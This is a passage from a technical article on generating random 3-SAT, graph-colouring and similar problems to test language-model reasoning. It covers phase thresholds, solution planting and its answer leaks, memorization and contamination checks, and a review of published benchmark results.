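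A fixed density also misplaces the hard region for small formulas. Sheshadri's 15-variable formula had 64 clauses, a density of 4.27, but extrapolating either fit to that size puts the 50% point at 72 or 73 clauses. Hazra and colleagues marked 4.267 on plots that pool formulas of 3 to 10 variables, whose 50% points are all well above that density. This has a limited effect because they defined the hard region by where both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas occurred in their data. But pooling sizes also combines curves with different midpoints, which makes the transition look wider than it is at any one size.

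The transition is gradual at these sizes. Near the 50% point, raising the density by 0.1 lowers the share of satisfiable formulas by about 6 percentage points at 20 variables and about 31 at 200. A sweep over many densities, like the one Skenderi and colleagues used, is therefore more informative than a single set placed at the supposed threshold.

### Discarding unsatisfiable formulas or planting a solution

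Many tests require a witness, so the builder may want only satisfiable formulas. The simplest way to get them is to generate formulas as before and discard the unsatisfiable ones. With 20 variables and 92 clauses, this takes about two draws for every formula kept, and the number rises with density. At 120 clauses, the expected number of witnesses is 0.115, so at most 11.5% of formulas are satisfiable and the builder needs at least eight or nine draws on average for each one.

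Discarding also requires a solver that can prove unsatisfiability, which limits how large the formulas can be. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore raised this objection in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*. They wanted to test local search on formulas with 10,000 variables, but the complete solvers they used could not practically handle even 1,000 variables near the threshold.

Planting produces a satisfiable formula without running a solver. The builder picks a random assignment A, then draws random clauses and rejects any that A violates. A therefore satisfies the finished formula, whatever its size or clause density.

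Planting, however, tends to produce formulas with more witnesses than typical satisfiable formulas have. Planting can produce a formula with 30 witnesses from 30 different choices of A, so it produces that formula 30 times as often as one with a single witness. At 20 variables and 92 clauses, planted formulas have about 31 witnesses on average, compared with about ten for satisfiable formulas obtained by generating random formulas and discarding unsatisfiable ones. A model that guesses or searches locally therefore has about three times as many possible correct answers.

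### How naive planting leaks the answer

Planting also leaves a trace in the clauses. Once three variables are chosen, there are eight ways to place the negations. The builder rejects the one that makes all three literals false under A, and the other seven are equally likely.

Any given literal agrees with A in four of the seven allowed patterns, since the other two literals can then be anything. It disagrees in only three, because the pattern in which all three literals disagree with A is rejected. So each literal agrees with A with probability 4/7, or about 57%.

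Anyone can exploit this by counting how often each variable appears plain and how often negated, then choosing the value that makes more of these literals true. In the 20-variable example, each variable appears about 14 times, and the majority value is right for about 14 of the 20 variables, against 10 for coin-flipping. At a density of 20, it is right for about 17. A local search that starts from these values has little left to correct. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, give the same 4/7 figure as the reason why majority counting and local search find planted solutions quickly.

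Achlioptas and colleagues measured how much the leak helps actual solvers. On formulas with 1,000 to 3,000 variables and densities from 20 to 60, the CDCL solver zChaff needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer branching decisions when there was a planted solution. Another solver, Satz, gained almost nothing because it always tries "false" first and so never uses the majority sign. A language model might use the leak unnoticed, since setting each variable to its more common sign is a natural first step when working through a formula by hand.

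### Repairs

Achlioptas and colleagues' own fix was to hide two opposite solutions, A and the assignment that reverses every value in A. They reject any clause that violates either solution. Each remaining clause is equally likely to have one or two literals that agree with A, so a literal agrees exactly half the time. These formulas were almost as hard for zChaff as random ones of the same density. Below the threshold, WalkSAT took just as long on them as on ordinary random formulas. But WalkSAT still solves them in polynomial time, because once it happens to drift towards one of the two solutions, nearby variables begin to pull it the same way.

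Jia and colleagues returned to a single hidden solution and changed the mix of clauses. They choose a clause in which t literals agree with A with probability proportional to q^t, for some q below one. Clauses that A satisfies several times over become rarer. The bias disappears when

(1 − q)(1 + q)² = 1,

which simplifies to q² + q = 1 and gives q ≈ 0.618. With a smaller q, most literals disagree with A, so a majority count leads away from the solution. Jia and colleagues call these formulas deceptive.

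| Method | One literal agrees | Two agree | Three agree | Chance that a given literal agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive planting | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Two opposite solutions | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Weighted, q = 0.618 | 57.3% | 35.4% | 7.3% | 50% |
| Weighted, q = 0.5 | 63.2% | 31.6% | 5.3% | 47.4% |

In their experiments at a density of 5.5, WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially with formula size even at q = 0.618, and faster for smaller q. At q = 0.4 and densities above about 5, it failed to solve formulas with only 200 variables within a hundred million steps.

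Deceptive planting makes problems hard only above a certain density. Below it, other satisfying assignments exist far from A, and a solver that follows the majority signs is led straight to them. Jia and colleagues calculate that for q = 0.5 these alternatives have disappeared by a density of about 5.6, well above the threshold, so a builder who plants deceptively at 4.3 may end up with easy problems. Deceptive planting also still leaks information about A, because a model trained on many such formulas could learn to take the minority sign.

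In *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012) asked when a planted formula is indistinguishable from a random one. In their method, quiet planting, they first choose the variables of each clause as usual and a hidden assignment in which half of all variables are true. For each clause, they then draw from a fixed distribution the number of literals that the hidden assignment makes true, and place the negations to match. The distribution must make each literal true half the time. According to their cavity-method calculation, which is not a rigorous proof, large formulas generated this way below the condensation density have the same distribution as ordinary random formulas.

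Different mixes of clauses can meet this condition. If a share s of the clauses has three agreeing literals, then a share 1/2 − 2s must have two and 1/2 + s must have one. Setting s = 0 gives the mix used for two opposite solutions, and s = 0.073 gives Jia and colleagues' balanced formulas. At the maximum, s = 1/4, every clause has an odd number of agreeing literals. The hidden assignment then satisfies a system of parity constraints that Gaussian elimination can solve, so a problem can be easy even when its literals are balanced.

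Planting is meant for formulas too large for solvers to prove unsatisfiable, which near the threshold means hundreds of variables or more. A language-model test with 20 or 75 variables doesn't need it, because a solver labels such formulas almost instantly and discarding the unsatisfiable ones leaves a fair sample of the satisfiable ones. The guarantee behind quiet planting also doesn't cover formulas this small. A builder who plants anyway should at least run the majority count and report how often it finds a satisfying assignment.

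### Colouring, Latin squares and Model RB

The same procedure works for other constraint problems. In graph colouring, each vertex of a network must be given one of a few colours so that no two joined vertices match. The average number of connections per vertex, c, takes the place of density, and a graph with N vertices has cN/2 edges. For three colours, Skenderi and colleagues put the threshold at c = 4.687. A 20-vertex graph at that value has 47 edges, chosen at random from 190 possible pairs. The builder should again measure the 50% point at the size in use. Swapping the colours turns any solution into five others, so the number of solutions is always a multiple of six, and the grader has to accept any of them.

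Planting is much safer for graph colouring. The builder colours the vertices at random, then adds edges only between vertices of different colours. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) shows that this simple method is already quiet, meaning that most properties of the planted graphs match those of ordinary random graphs. Colours have no equivalent of a negation sign, so there is no majority to count. If the colours are equally common, a vertex's number of neighbours gives no information about its colour either.

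A builder can also sample graphs without regard to the threshold. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, used all 63 graphs on four vertices with at least one edge and all 1,023 on five. For six to eight vertices, they took up to 50 graphs for each possible number of edges. They sorted the colourable graphs by how often a simple program succeeded in 10,000 runs on each, colouring one vertex after another and stopping at the first contradiction. They divided the uncolourable graphs by whether they contained an obvious obstruction, such as four mutually joined vertices when only three colours were allowed. For graphs this small, such sorting is probably more informative than distance from a threshold defined for infinitely large graphs.

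Latin squares are another source of problems guaranteed to have a solution. A Latin square is a grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and column, like a Sudoku without the boxes. The builder starts from a complete square, erases some cells and asks for the missing symbols. The hardest squares have an intermediate number of holes, because with few holes the remaining symbols force nearly every entry, and with very many there are plenty of ways to fill them. The original square is a planted solution, and it too can leave clues that help a solver find it. In the easiest complete square to write down, each row is the row above shifted by one place. Shuffling the rows, columns and symbols hides this pattern but does not remove it, so a careful builder samples from all Latin squares.

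Model RB suits problems whose variables take many values. It has n variables with n^a values each, and r·n·ln n constraints. Each constraint picks k variables and forbids a fraction p of their combinations of values. The expected number of solutions is

exp(n · ln n · (a + r · ln(1 − p))),

which switches from huge to tiny at r = −a / ln(1 − p). In 3-SAT the corresponding estimate is too high by almost one clause per variable. For Model RB, Xu and Li proved in 2000 that it is exact under mild conditions on a, k and p, so the builder knows where the threshold lies for large n without a simulation. *Hiding solutions in model RB* (2021) reports that planting does little harm either, with planted problems almost as hard as unplanted ones.

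The drawback for language models is that the problems are long. With 20 variables, a = 0.8, k = 2 and p = 0.25, each variable has 11 values and the threshold falls at 167 constraints. Each constraint forbids about 30 pairs of values, so the full problem lists about 5,000. The 3-SAT formula with 20 variables has 92 clauses.

### Bare formula or story

The last choice before the test is how to word the problem. Hazra and colleagues used both a bare formula and the menu puzzle. In the formula version, the model reads a list of clauses in which numbers stand for variables and a minus sign means "not", so [−9, 10, −7] means ¬x9 ∨ x10 ∨ ¬x7. In the menu version, the same clause might become "Jay likes nachos and dislikes pie and ratatouille." The model then has to return a list of dishes to order and a list of dishes to leave out. The 20-variable example would need 20 dishes and 92 diners.

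A bare formula is shorter than a story and tests little besides search. But it looks exactly like the SAT problems in textbooks and code, so a model may recognise it and imitate a known method. Stories are less like that material, but the model has to translate them, so a wrong answer may come from misreading. Misreading seems to account for only a small part of the menu puzzle's difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo translated menus into formulas accurately enough that, when a solver solved the formulas, accuracy was nearly 100% at all densities. Without the solver, its accuracy was much lower, with no significant difference between the story and formula versions.

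Wording does affect results for other models and problems. Heyman and Zylberberg described the same colouring problems as abstract graphs, as cities that must not honour the same person with a monument if a highway joins them, and as friends who refuse to wear the same colour of shirt. Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were worse than their own average at colouring the colourable graphs in the shirt version, but better at recognising the uncolourable ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than its average on the shirt version overall. The reasoning models o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 generally made more mistakes with shirts than with abstract graphs. A fourth version changed only the request. Instead of asking whether a colouring was possible, it told the model to give one or say that none existed. Where this made a difference, it mostly led to more errors on uncolourable graphs. Results from a single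 wording therefore combine the model's reasoning with the effect of the wording, so a builder should use at least two wordings if the budget allows.

With fixed templates, a simple program can turn the story back into the formula, which guarantees that the two match. In *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language models write the stories instead. This gives more varied puzzles, but a model can drop a condition or change its meaning, so they checked all 2,100 puzzles with both language models and a solver, and had people validate a subset.

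The prompt also has to specify how to answer when no solution exists. Hazra and colleagues asked for empty lists, or an empty dictionary in the formula version. One of their published examples contains a statement that solving 10 variables by hand is unfeasible, followed by an empty dictionary. A grading program would treat this as a claim that the formula is unsatisfiable and mark it correct whenever that was true. Asking for an explicit phrase such as "no solution" distinguishes that claim from giving up. Heyman and Zylberberg reviewed by hand any reply in which their program found no clear answer. About 1.5% of Llama 3.1's replies to the seven-vertex problems in the abstract version gave no definite answer, and they counted these as neither right nor wrong.

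## Does a freshly generated problem rule out memorization?

A new random formula rules out recall of the problem itself, provided the formula is large enough and nobody has published it. Choosing 85 different clauses from the 9,120 possible on 20 variables gives about 10^208 formulas. Many of these have the same structure, because renaming the variables, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout, changes only how a formula looks. These changes can produce at most 2.6 × 10^24 versions of one formula, which leaves more than 10^183 structurally different formulas.

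Training data is tiny by comparison. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) mention that Meta trained some versions of Llama 4 on 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An 85-clause formula takes at least 255 tokens, one for each literal. Even if the training data had contained only such formulas, it would have held at most about 120 billion of them. The chance that a new formula matches any of them, in disguise or not, would be less than 1 in 10^172.

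The argument that a freshly generated problem can't have been memorized fails for very small formulas, such as the smallest that Hazra and colleagues used. Three variables allow only eight three-literal clauses, which form 255 possible sets, or 21 if sets that differ only by renaming or negating variables count as the same. A model could easily have seen them all in training.

### The BeyondBench argument

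Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, built a whole benchmark on this kind of counting. It generates problems for 44 tasks, including SAT, Sudoku and graph colouring. Let q be the probability that a random training sample is one of the test problems. After N independent samples, the probability of at least one match is

1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−qN).

Suppose a fixed benchmark has 10,000 problems from a space of 10^12, and the training data has 10^11 samples from the same space. The expected number of matches, qN, is then 1,000, so at least one match is practically certain. BeyondBench draws each problem from a space that its builders estimate contains more than 10^15 problems. If the training data contains fewer than 10^12 of them, a given new problem has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the training data.

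The weak point is their count of problems, which multiplies the number of parameter settings by the number of random seeds (the numbers that start the generator). Different seeds can produce the same problem. Their SAT problems have 3 to 8 variables and 5 to 20 clauses. If every clause has three different variables and none repeats, the largest setting allows about 10^34 formulas and the smallest only 56. However many seeds are used, those 56 reduce to three distinct problems, because the rest differ only by renaming variables or swapping a variable with its negation.

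A large space also doesn't protect a test set that anyone can reproduce. Srivastava and colleagues used seed 42 in all their experiments and published the code. They also tested whether GPT-5 could look up the answers online. Web search raised its score by 16 points on MATH500, a fixed set of mathematics problems, but by at most 1.5 points on BeyondBench's hard tasks. This shows that the answers were not on the web, but future models could still train on them.

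Fixed sets of puzzles do end up in training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, word for word. The Olmo team had tried to filter out test problems but made an error, which it has since fixed.

A model can benefit from earlier exposure to related material even if the test problem was not in its training data. It may have memorized a famous formula, learned to respond to a cue that the generator leaves, or practised a solving procedure, perhaps on problems from the same generator.

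### Famous formulas and the relabelling experiment

Pigeonhole formulas are a standard example in textbooks on logic and computation. They encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing, which is impossible. With four pigeons and three holes, there are 12 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Four clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and 18 more forbid any two pigeons from sharing one.

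Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, wrote the formulas for three to seven holes in standard form and made 15 altered versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals within them. Each altered version is still unsatisfiable, and its shortest resolution proof is as long as the original's. The models only had to say whether each formula was satisfiable.

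Llama 3.3 judged all five standard formulas correctly. On the altered versions, its accuracy was .067, or about 5 out of 75, with a drop of at least 86 percentage points on each formula. Llama 4's accuracy rose from .00 to .067, and the entire increase came from the smallest formula. Because Llama 4's accuracy started at zero and could not fall, this result can't show that its answers don't depend on names and order.

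An accuracy of .067 is far worse than chance. In Verma's main experiment Llama 3.3 almost always gave a verdict, so it presumably called nearly all the altered formulas satisfiable. It also called most random unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. Its correct answers on the standard versions therefore look like exceptions to this pattern, and recall is the obvious explanation.

Verma is more cautious, because with only five base formulas, even five drops out of five give a p-value of .0625, above the usual cutoff for significance. He also tried satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 19% of these unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random formulas of the same size and density. Recalling the pattern would produce a difference in this direction, but the model avoided the mistake on four out of five lookalikes. For Llama 4 the difference was only two points,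 and the results fell short of the threshold Verma had set in advance for claiming that models recognise the pattern. He concludes that surface form strongly affects Llama 3.3's answers, but leaves the cause open.

Another plausible cause is that shuffling scatters related clauses, which are grouped when a pigeonhole formula is written in the usual way. A model that works through the clauses in order could make mistakes for that reason alone, even if it had never memorized the formula.

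### Reordering, filler and repetition

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, tested the effect of order on formulas that are not famous. They used 2-SAT, where they could control exactly why each formula was satisfiable or not. They generated four main families:

- A loop of implications leads from a literal to its negation and back, so the formula is unsatisfiable.
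- A few variables are free, and every other variable must equal one of them or its opposite.
- Some variables can take only one value, and the remaining clauses are easy to satisfy.
- One clause joins a group of clauses without negations to a group in which every literal is negated.

A program turned each clause into a sentence saying, for example, that either one person is on the blue team or another is on the red team. When a formula was satisfiable, the models had to give an assignment that satisfied it.

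Shuffling the clauses changed accuracy significantly in all four families, and in the free-variable family it improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that grouping related clauses had led the models to settle too early on a wrong structure. Moving only the joining clause in the last family made no significant difference. Order can therefore matter a lot when there is no well-known formula to recall, which makes it harder to treat Verma's result as evidence of memorization.

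Filler clauses contain only new variables and can always be satisfied, so they don't affect the answer. Adding 25 of them to a 75-clause formula, or 30 to a 20-clause one, significantly lowered accuracy in every family except the implication loops. A solver could handle such clauses separately with almost no computation.

To test the effect of renaming, the researchers took a formula of 50 clauses from the fixed-value family and added a copy with new variable names. Anyone who notices the copy can solve the formula once and reuse the answer. These 100 clauses were about as hard for the models as 100 different ones, and the models' written working rarely mentioned the repetition. If a model misses a renamed copy in the same prompt, it seems unlikely to recognise a renamed formula from its training data.

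Six fixed wording templates gave similar results, but accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model hid each clause by rewriting it as a short piece of a detective, spy or heist story.

### Cues from the generator

Random formulas with many clauses are usually unsatisfiable, so a model can guess the answer from the length of the problem. Suppose a test uses 20 variables and spreads its densities (clauses per variable) evenly from 2 to 8. A rule that answers "unsatisfiable" whenever the density is above 4.6 would be right roughly nine times in ten, judging by how quickly the share of satisfiable formulas falls with density at this size. The rule doesn't depend on which literals the clauses contain, so it works just as well on new formulas.

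The models Verma tested were not using this rule. His random unsatisfiable formulas had a density of 6, where the rule is almost always right, yet Llama 3.3 scored .27 on them, Mistral Large 3 scored .02 and Llama 4 scored zero. A model trained on a generator's output could still learn the rule, along with any majority sign that a planted solution creates.

Asking for a witness defeats this kind of guessing on satisfiable formulas. In the 2-SAT experiments, Llama 3.3 correctly labeled every ten-clause formula in the free-variable family "satisfiable" but gave a valid witness for only 1.7% of them.

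### SATQuest

*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with the length cue by generating formulas in pairs. Each pair has one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula, with the same number of literals and nearly the same structure. A model gets credit on the decision problem only if it judges both correctly. The test set has 140 pairs with 3 to 16 variables and four clauses per variable.

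The benchmark has five kinds of question. A model may have to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, find an assignment that satisfies it, or satisfy as many clauses as possible. For unsatisfiable formulas, it may also have to find a minimal set of clauses whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, or a minimal set that is contradictory by itself. The answer is always a string of zeros and ones, and a program checks it and accepts any valid solution.

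Each question comes in four formats. A clause might appear in mathematical notation as x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3, or as "1 -2 3 0" in DIMACS, the standard file format for solvers. It might also become a story about which cookies will make a friend happy, or a reversed story about which cookies will make her unhappy. The table gives the share of satisfiable formulas for which three reasoning models found a witness, in a single run:

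| Format | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical notation | 86% | 76% | 85% |
| DIMACS | 87% | 67% | 75% |
| Story | 90% | 57% | 39% |
| Reversed story | 80% | 61% | 50% |

o3-mini did about equally well in all four. The other two were clearly best in mathematical notation, which Zhao and colleagues describe as common in training data. DIMACS contains the same information with less clutter, so extra reading can't explain why they did worse on it. In their working, both models often tried to reason directly with the numbers and misread what a clause required.

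Zhao and colleagues also used their checking program to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that had found witnesses for only 18% of the formulas in mathematical notation. They rewarded the model for each correct answer, using a training set of 3,000 pairs with 3 to 8 variables and densities from 2.1 to 4.0.

Training the model on witness problems in mathematical notation raised its accuracy on test problems of the same kind, including formulas larger than any in training. The improvement can't come from recalling solutions, and suggests that the model learned steps that carry over to larger problems. Training on the harder task of satisfying as many clauses as possible also improved its ability to find witnesses, but the reverse was not true.

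The gains hardly carried over to DIMACS or to stories. On DIMACS problems, the trained model wrote long but faulty reasoning in the style it had practised. Training directly on stories helped little, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to the model being weak at stories to begin with.

### Training on the generator itself

Srivastava and colleagues tested the effect of deliberately training models on problems from a benchmark's generator. They produced 66,000 problems with a different seed, trained five models on them and then ran the usual test. Qwen2.5-7B's overall score rose from 36.12% to 57.4%. More than half of that gain came from the first fifth of the training problems.

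| Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.62% | 89.2% |
| Medium | 30.32% | 68.4% |
| Hard | 16.42% | 28.6% |

Training on the actual test questions of MATH, a fixed benchmark, raised the same model's score from 52.4% to 97.8%. Generating fresh problems therefore removes much of what a developer could gain by cheating, but a gain of 21 points is still larger than many differences between models on a leaderboard.

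Srivastava and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on hard tasks to NP-completeness. That can't explain the result on their SAT problems, because eight variables have only 256 possible assignments, few enough to check one by one. They also conclude that all the improvement comes from learning genuine algorithms, because the training problems came from a different seed. But a model that practices on a generator also learns answer formats and typical answers, and they did not test the trained models on tasks outside the benchmark.

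### Is a practised procedure memorization or reasoning?

Suppose a model has practised on thousands of 3-SAT formulas and solves new ones by the same steps. Srivastava and colleagues consider this genuine learning, and think their benchmark should measure it. They have a good case, because DPLL is itself a fixed procedure, and a model that applies it to a new formula still has to carry out the search rather than look up the steps. Similarly, a student who learned long division from a teacher still has to work out the answer to each new problem.

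The opposing argument is that people use a reasoning score to predict how a model will do on other problems. If practice raises the score without improving performance on those other problems, the score no longer supports that prediction, even if the model solved every test problem rather than recalling the answers. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for cases where training on some items of a benchmark improves results on its unseen items but not on related benchmarks.

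Training Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, raised its accuracy from 66% to about 87% on both the half used for training and the unseen half. Accuracy stayed flat on a separate set of detective puzzles, although the model was close to guessing on those from the start. Training on half of ZebraLogic raised accuracy on the other half from 36.9% to 43.4%, but this gain is harder to interpret because many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo's training data.

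SATQuest gives some support to each side. The trained model improved on a test that included larger formulas, as it should if it had learned a procedure. But it failed when the same formulas were written in a different notation, even though a person who had learned to solve them could quickly learn the new symbols. Perhaps the model could search for solutions but couldn't reliably read DIMACS notation.

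Success on large, new formulas after practice is good evidence that a model can carry out a search in that notation, which "memorization" does not describe well. But it is poor evidence of general reasoning ability unless the model also improves on kinds of problems it has not practised.

### Practical safeguards

A builder can publish the generator and keep the seed secret, but the seed has to be hard to guess. Anyone with the code can try common seeds such as 42. A 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion test sets, however many formulas are possible in principle, so a long random seed is safer. If the builder publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed before the test and the seed itself afterwards, others can confirm that nobody picked a convenient set of problems.

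Once the builder sends the problems to a company's model, the company has a copy and the problems are no longer secret. Each round of testing therefore needs a newly generated set of problems, which must be the same for every model in that round. A model's score will vary by chance from round to round. If a model solves half of all problems, its scores on two sets of 300 will typically differ by about four percentage points.

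Renamed and shuffled copies are most useful for well-known or published formulas, where a large drop in accuracy is a reason to suspect recall. For a fresh random formula, they add no protection against memorization, because the generator was just as likely to produce any of the renamed versions, but they do show how much a model depends on presentation. Verma treats all versions of a formula as one case in his analysis, because 15 copies of five formulas are only five independent problems.

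Another check is to change a problem's content while keeping its appearance. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. It alters all or part of one character's statement and leaves the rest of the puzzle unchanged. If the change alters the solution, a model that repeats a memorized answer will get it wrong. SATQuest's pairs can serve the same purpose.

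Developers cannot rule out memorization just by filtering test problems out of their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several published filtering methods on reworded copies of programming problems, and no single method caught more than 6.5% of the copies. Most such filters look for matching text, and a formula with its variables renamed and its parts reordered may share little text with the original.

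To detect whether a model has trained on a test's generator, the test's builder needs problems from a different generator. A 3-SAT test could include a few graph-colouring problems, or formulas in an unusual notation, from a generator that the builder has never released. If a new model improves greatly on 3-SAT but not at all on these problems, training on the 3-SAT generator's problems is a likely explanation. The comparison works only if models already score well above chance on the held-out problems, and the builder has to replace the unreleased generator once its problems become public.

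## How does model accuracy change across the threshold?

Accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold and then rose again in the first experiment to test language models on both sides of it. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Reason?*, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo and five other models random 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables, at densities from 1 to 11. In 2025 they repeated the experiment with newer models on about 5,000 formulas. Both times, the models read either a bare formula or the menu puzzle, and had to either decide whether a witness exists or find one.

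### Formulas with up to ten variables

Of the six models that Hazra and colleagues tested in 2024, only GPT-4 Turbo recovered accuracy at high densities. When asked to find a satisfying assignment, it did well on formulas with few clauses, and its accuracy dropped to about 10% near the threshold. It improved again as most formulas became unsatisfiable and the right answer became "no solution". The other five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, declined and stayed low, a pattern the researchers call easy-hard-hard. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy at low densities and lowered it at high ones, but accuracy near the threshold remained low.

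By 2025 it was common for accuracy to dip near the threshold and recover beyond it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 all showed this pattern when they had to find a witness (an assignment that satisfies the formula), with accuracy falling to about 10%. Hazra and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was more accurate in the hard region than the other four were in the easy ones. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, so a larger network can't explain the difference between those two. R1 was also about equally accurate whether a formula had few witnesses or many, while the others did better with many. Its written working looked like a search with backtracking. Even so, R1 often correctly classified a formula as satisfiable but failed to find a witness. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced all five.

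Hazra and colleagues also tested models on two kinds of formula that programs can solve quickly, 2-SAT and Horn-SAT. In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one literal without a negation, so unit propagation alone determines whether the formula is satisfiable. Most models' accuracy dipped near the 2-SAT threshold, at density 1, but showed no clear pattern on Horn-SAT. R1 was almost perfect on both.

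Hazra and colleagues read the 2-SAT dip as a sign that models are sensitive to how hard the problems are. That seems too strong, because their 2-SAT densities start at 1, which leaves no data from below the threshold, and only 4,860 of the 29,600 formulas are satisfiable. A model that always answered "no solution" would score 84% on the whole set and do worst at the lowest densities. 2-SAT problems are also not hard near their threshold.

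### How far guessing goes

When accuracy dips and then recovers across the threshold, it mirrors a solver's effort, which rises and then falls. Guessing can produce the same dip and recovery, so the shape alone doesn't show that the model is searching.

In the decision task, a model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy equal to the share of satisfiable formulas at each density. As density rises, its accuracy falls from near 100% towards zero. In the pool of 60,000 formulas from the 2024 experiment, 39,909 were satisfiable, so this model would have scored 66.5% overall.

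A model can also guess from density, answering "satisfiable" below the 50% point and "unsatisfiable" above it. The accuracy of this strategy is near 100% at both ends of the density range and falls to 50% in the middle, where solver effort is highest. Verma raises the same objection to tests near the threshold, where density and solver effort change together.

Finding a witness is harder to fake, but a crude procedure can still score well on formulas with ten variables. It gives each variable the value that makes more of its literals true, checks the clauses, and answers "no solution" if any clause fails. By a rough calculation, these values satisfy about 80% of formulas at density 1, a little under half at density 2 and fewer than 10% at 4.3. "No solution" is correct more often as density rises, so the procedure's accuracy reaches a minimum of around 20% slightly below the threshold, then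 climbs towards 100% at density 11.

That is an easy-hard-easy curve produced without any search, and its low point is above the 10% that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o reached. This doesn't show that these models counted signs. Hazra and colleagues suspected that models do well at high densities partly because they associate long problems with unsatisfiability. The recovery at high densities is therefore poor evidence of reasoning. R1's results are more convincing because it stayed well above this level in the hard region, where neither shortcut works well.

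### Formulas with 75 variables

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on 75-variable formulas, with 320 at each of the densities 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. They asked each model for a verdict and, if the formula was satisfiable, a value for each variable. They measured accuracy by the verdict alone.

Most of the models answered "satisfiable" at every density. Their accuracy was at or near 100% at a density of 3.5, where every formula was satisfiable, and close to zero from 5.0 upwards. Only GPT-5 roughly followed the true curve. It called fewer formulas satisfiable as density rose, but the decline came later and was much more gradual than the real one. OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model, also responded somewhat to density.

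We can estimate the two guessers' scores on the same test from Crawford and Auton's measurements. By interpolation, half of 75-variable formulas are satisfiable at a density of about 4.30, and near that point the satisfiable share falls by roughly 15 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in density.

| Density | Always "satisfiable" | Guessing from density |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 4.0 | about 90% | about 90% |
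| 4.5 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 5.0 | about 0% | about 100% |
| 5.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Average | about 42% | about 94% |

Most of the models match the left-hand guesser at both ends of the range. GPT-5 beats that guesser at high densities, but it doesn't beat the guesser that uses density alone, because GPT-5 still called some formulas satisfiable at densities where none were. A model could therefore follow the solver's curve more closely than GPT-5 did without looking at any literals, so a close match would not have shown that GPT-5 was reasoning. Because GPT-5 did not match the curve closely, we can tell that it was not simply applying the density rule.

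The ranking of the other models is also somewhat suspect. Zhang and colleagues place GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is not a reasoning model, in the second tier with o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model. Its F1 score for detecting unsatisfiable formulas was around 0.5. F1 combines the share of unsatisfiable formulas that a model catches with the share of its "unsatisfiable" verdicts that are right. From density 5.0 upwards, every such verdict is right, so a model can score 0.5 by answering "unsatisfiable" at random one time in three.

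o1's advantage at high densities may also owe something to a different habit. It answered "unsatisfiable" more often than the rest of the leading group, and Zhang and colleagues name it as the exception to the high accuracy at density 3.5, where that answer was always wrong. They draw a similar lesson from these results, that ordinary accuracy says too little here, and go on to use closely matched pairs of formulas.

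### Why only one study found a dip

The results look contradictory because the tasks rewarded different default answers. In Hazra and colleagues' search task, a model that claims a formula is satisfiable gets no credit without a valid satisfying assignment, while an empty answer counts as correct whenever the formula is unsatisfiable. The accuracy of models that give up on long problems therefore recovers at high densities. In the sweep with 75 variables, answering "satisfiable" without an assignment earned full marks at a density of 3.5 and none at 5.0. Most of the models kept giving that answer, so their accuracy fell as density increased.

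The five weaker models from 2024 fit this explanation. Their accuracy also failed to recover at high densities, even though they had the same search task as GPT-4 Turbo. The shape of the accuracy curve at high densities depends heavily on how readily a model answers "no solution", and much less on whether dense formulas are easy for it.

Formula size also matters below the threshold. At density 4.3, a model has 43 clauses to check with ten variables and about 320 with 75. If it handles each clause correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it checks all 43 without a mistake 65% of the time but all 320 only 4% of the time. At density 3.5, 75-variable formulas already have 262 or 263 clauses, so most models would probably have failed there too if the scoring had required a correct witness and not only a correct verdict.

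At the same density, the mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas also varies with the number of variables. At density 4.267, roughly 85% of formulas with three to ten variables are satisfiable (an extrapolated figure), compared with about 55% of formulas with 75 variables. At density 5, about half of the ten-variable formulas are satisfiable, but hardly any of the larger ones are.

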